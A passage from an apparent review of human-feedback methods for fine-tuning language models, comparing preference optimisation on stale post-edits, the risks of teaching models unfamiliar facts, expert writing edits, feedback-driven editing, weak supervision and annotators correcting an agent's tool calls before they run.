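| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
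| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the limit at each position | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Downward push alone | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward push and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, human judges | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

DPO changed almost nothing. SFT improved fluency but lost 3.3 points on terminology, which left it only 1.8 points ahead overall. StalePO gained 14.9 points. Professional translators who judged 2,000 of the Hindi segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points, although they saw a much larger improvement in fluency than the model judge did. On Turkish, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2, but no humans checked these results.

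Accuracy, however, fell by 5.4 points for Hindi according to the model judge and by 3.5 according to the translators. The model had learned to simplify and sometimes did so where it shouldn't. The translators attributed most of the loss to minor cases of text left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. This tradeoff may be acceptable for software menus, but probably not for medicine leaflets.

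Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, and most of their evidence fits. Each part did almost nothing alone, and StalePO without its anchor stayed near the starting model. But the downward push and the anchor together gave half of the gain without the limit at each position, and they didn't test the anchor and the limit without the downward push. Each method also had only one training run, so the error margins, such as ±0.4 on the 14.9 points, come from repeated sampling of one trained model and don't show how much a second training run would differ. Company policy kept the absolute pass rates secret, so readers can't tell whether the 14.9 points closed most of the remaining gap or a small part of it.

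The comparison leaves out SFT followed by preference training, which worked best for Berger and colleagues. SFT on stale edits might have made the model worse, since it teaches the old system's wording, but testing the combination would have shown whether the new loss was necessary. The comparison also leaves out fresh edits of GPT-OSS's own translations. Comparing a few thousand of those with the 24,000 old ones would show how much quality a company gives up by reusing the edits it already has.

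The study also casts doubt on the common practice of scoring models by their similarity to human edits. With the edits as references, SFT raised the BLEU score from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO, otherwise the best method, lowered it to 36.4, the worst result. StalePO had learned to use the everyday English loanword for "enter" that the style guide required, while the edits used a formal Hindi word. Any test that scores a model against old edits, including the word-overlap scores for SALT, can therefore penalise a model for improving on them.

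StalePO isn't a general replacement for DPO. Dhaipule and colleagues say that it can't improve a model that already beats the edits in every respect, and that methods that imitate the preferred text suit edits that are better throughout. To find out which case applies, a developer with old edits could have raters blindly compare a few hundred of them with the new model's answers, one criterion at a time.

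## What can people add by writing, and when does it help?

Ranking can only choose among answers that the model has already written. If each rollout has a probability p of being good enough, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of n will do is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of four rollouts is good enough is 94% if half of the model's answers are good enough, 34% if one in ten is, and 4% if one in a hundred is. At one in a hundred, an annotator would have to read 69 rollouts to have a 50% chance of finding a good one. In the onPanda trial, ranking found a usable answer for 52% of prompts.

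When all the answers are poor, rankers can still put the least bad one first. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) argue in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that both answers in a pair may be equally poor, and that forcing a choice between two undesirable ones doesn't improve alignment. This is slightly overstated, because a model can learn which of two mistakes is worse, but it fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that a weak model learned little from pairs of its own answers.

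An annotator who writes can supply the missing answer. The risk is that the new text contains facts the model has never learned.

### Facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning new facts makes a model answer other questions wrongly. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions. They put each question to the model 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. By this definition, 36% of the questions were unknown.

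They then trained the model on one kind of fact at a time and tested it on different questions. The last column covers only test questions that the model reliably answered correctly before training.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy, stopping at the best point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
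| Model sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm grew as it learned them. Stopping training after 5 to 10 passes over the data largely avoided this harm. The researchers estimated by regression that switching a tenth of the training set from known to unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points once the model has learned them all.

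*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes hallucinations after fine-tuning to interference between new facts and similar ones the model has stored. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made false statements about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that a code such as "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even with many new facts. Self-distillation, here a penalty for drifting from the starting model's predictions, let the model learn the new facts and keep the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a related effect, in which the words of newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

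Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset that is closer to annotated answers than short factual questions are. They split each human answer into single claims, asked the base model five questions about each claim, and collected two answers to each question. If the model couldn't recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the human answer without it. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test.

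The table shows how the trained models did when they wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The base model's own answers | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Its own answers, without unsupported claims | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human answers, without claims it couldn't recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

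Removing the unfamiliar claims cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. The model refused to write half of the biographies, nearly always those of people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

Training on the model's own answers did not reduce false claims. Data close to a model's own output may protect its other abilities, as it did in the experiments on forgetting, but it also repeats the model's mistakes.

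Many corrections probably carry little risk. If the model gives "China" a probability of 0.3 in the Everest answer, it can already produce that fact some of the time, and Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from facts the model sometimes got right. The danger is in details the model would never produce, such as the name of the village where a climber was born. An editor could leave those out unless the question asks for them.

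### What professional writers changed

A model may also be unable to supply style by sampling. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The paragraphs were mostly fiction and averaged 205 words. Writers earned $100 for a batch of 25, which took about three hours, or roughly $4 and seven minutes per paragraph.

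The writers made 8,035 edits. Three quarters replaced a passage, 18% deleted one, and 8% added much. The most common complaints were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless explanation (18%) and clichés (17%), and the proportions were similar for all three models. Some edits added content, such as when one writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with a statement that a character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black.

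Twelve of the writers later ranked versions of 200 paragraphs they hadn't edited from 1 (best) to 3, without knowing which was which. The writers' versions averaged 1.5 and the originals 2.51. The models' edits averaged 1.99 whether a writer or a model had chosen the passages to change, so the writers' choices gave no visible help, and their advantage came from the rewriting. But the judges had much the same training as the editors, and other readers might care less about clichés.

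In a 2025 paper, the same researchers used an enlarged set of 1,282 edited paragraphs to train reward models of writing quality. Averaged over five test sets, the best one picked the better text 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. It may partly have learned to recognise AI-written text, since a commercial AI detector with no training in quality scored 65.0%. On preferences from ordinary chatbot users, the reward model did no better than chance (51.0%).

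They also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the writers' edits so that the models could edit drafts step by step. For each of 100 drafts, the trained editor produced 20 versions, and the reward model discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving version and the highest-scoring version. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one. Learning to edit helped only a little, and most of the gain came from using the reward model to choose among many edits.

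### Written feedback and edits at scale

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected edits of general chatbot answers for NVIDIA. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through the companies Scale AI and Translated. Three to five people wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, and a separate group edited the answer to follow the feedback, without help from language models. This produced 14,461 edited answers. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the work took or what it paid, though Translated's annotators earned at least their local minimum wage.

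They left out answers that most annotators called perfectly helpful, as well as those that most called not helpful at all, since the unhelpful ones would have needed a complete rewrite rather than an edit.

Some editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to incentives, because deleting text is easier than writing it.

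They used the data to train two models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one to write feedback and one to edit. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. This is probably because human editors keep most of an answer, so a model can score well in training by copying. They stopped the copying with a round of reinforcement learning that penalised both copying and edits that ignored the feedback.

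The researchers then improved answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA's own model, and tested them on Arena Hard. This benchmark uses a language model to score answers to difficult user questions.

| Method | Arena Hard score |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | 85.0 |
| One answer, edited without feedback | 84.5 |
| One answer, edited with feedback | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 answers | 88.5 |
| Eight answers, edited with more feedback, best one chosen | 91.0 |

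The last two methods used about the same amount of computation. Choosing among more samples helped, and editing them first helped more, although the margins of error of 1 to 1.5 points nearly cover the difference. In a human check of 44 prompts, 16 answers were better after editing, 7 were worse and 21 were about the same. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

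Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 21,850 answers from the full system so that the models would write better answers without editing. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was learning from a stronger model's drafts. Nemotron is the fairer comparison because it was trained on improved versions of its own answers, and its score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Neither research team trained a model directly on the human-edited answers and compared it with one trained on rankings of the same answers.

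### When the people who write make mistakes

This assumes that people write better answers than the model. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when they don't. In most of their experiments, a small model stood in for a fallible person. It wrote faulty answers for a larger model to learn from, then compared the larger model's outputs. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

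SFT still worked fairly well, and the larger model gave better answers than the ones it had learned from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on unreliable comparisons then added little or nothing. With a small β, the model moved far from its starting state and learned the errors in the comparisons, while with a large β it stayed close to that state and kept the errors it had learned from the faulty answers.

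Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the training data. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and have each model answer the other half's prompts. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing one. Preferred new answers replace the old ones, starting with the most confident judgements, up to 15% of answers per round. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on the repaired data. This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings, whereas replacing answers without any comparison made the model worse.

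Ye and colleagues also tried it with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation. Two rounds of repair again improved the model more than DPO did. GPT-4o judged the results. The task was easy enough that the workers' comparisons were probably quite reliable.

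The researchers say that the data improves as long as annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. That holds only if the model's answers are about as good as the human ones. Suppose annotators choose correctly on 70% of the prompts where exactly one of the two answers is right. This improves the data if the human answers were right on 50% of those prompts, but makes it worse if they were right on 90%. Comparing careful edits with the model's answers therefore helps only if the annotators are very reliable. Editors also start from the model's draft, so they are less likely to make an error like the one about the forest.

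### Where token-level correction stops helping

The advantage of token-level correction shrinks as errors get closer together, and how close they are varies a lot by task. In StepFun's production data, annotators made about one correction per 90 tokens in image answers and one per 17 tokens in spoken replies. Yang and colleagues recommend switching to free-form editing when errors are dense, which is in effect post-editing.

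Creative writing is probably a poor fit for token-level correction. The professional writers changed something about every 27 words, and the three models shared the same bad habits. An annotator who replaced the first cliché would get a new continuation with new clichés. Some faults, such as an answer being twice as long as it should be, also have no first wrong token.

Yang and colleagues describe the need for an interface with continuation and token probabilities as a mild constraint. The official services for DeepSeek, Kimi, Doubao and StepFun's models support both, as do the common programs for running open models. But the constraint is serious for a developer whose model's interface lacks these functions, because corrections made with another model wouldn't be on-policy.

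The list of candidates may also influence the annotator. People who work with automated suggestions sometimes accept one that they wouldn't have thought of or preferred, which is called automation bias. Annotators took 75% of their corrections to image answers and 88% of their corrections to spoken replies from the list. The right word may usually have been there, or they may have settled for an acceptable one because clicking is quicker than typing. Post-editors are influenced in a similar way, since the translators' edits in the study of stale preferences stayed closer to the old system's wording than to the new model's.

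The probability colours could do more harm. An annotator who checks the improbable words first is likely to skim over a false statement to which the model gave high probability. Yang and colleagues didn't test for either effect. They could test for them by hiding the list and the colours from some annotators.

### Correcting an agent's steps

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Suppose a user asks an agent on Wednesday 7 October to book a table for four on Friday, and the agent searches for Saturday 10 October instead.

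If an agent searches for a restaurant table on Saturday instead of Friday, a post-editor can change the date in the finished record, but the search results will still list Saturday's tables, and the editor would have to invent Friday's. Ranking would require the agent to complete several runs, each of which might book a real table on the wrong day. In onPanda, the agent can wait for approval before each tool call, so the annotator can correct a call before it runs.

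| The agent proposes | The annotator's step | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a table on 10 October | Changes 10 to 9 and approves | The search runs and finds one table, at 21:30 |
| Book the table at 21:30 | Rejects the call, noting that the user should decide | Nothing is booked, and the software keeps the rejected version as a negative example |
| Ask the user whether 21:30 is too late | Accepts | The trajectory becomes an SFT sample |

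onPanda converts an agent's structured message into the tokens the model generates, including the markers around a tool call, so that annotators can correct them like ordinary text. It then converts the corrected tokens back into a call that the tool can run. onPanda connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and to existing agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex. An earlier tool, Reptile, also lets annotators edit and run an agent's commands, but only in a terminal and almost entirely by typing.

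If the annotator notices the wrong date only after the booking, cutting the trajectory back to the search does not cancel the reservation. Projects that use real services therefore need a resettable test copy of those services, or annotators who catch every harmful call before it runs.

Some mistakes also become visible only later. An agent's search of the wrong folder may look reasonable until, three steps on, the file turns out to be missing. Yang and colleagues plan to let annotators revise earlier turns using such feedback. They ran no controlled comparison on agent tasks, so nobody yet knows how much time the method saves there.
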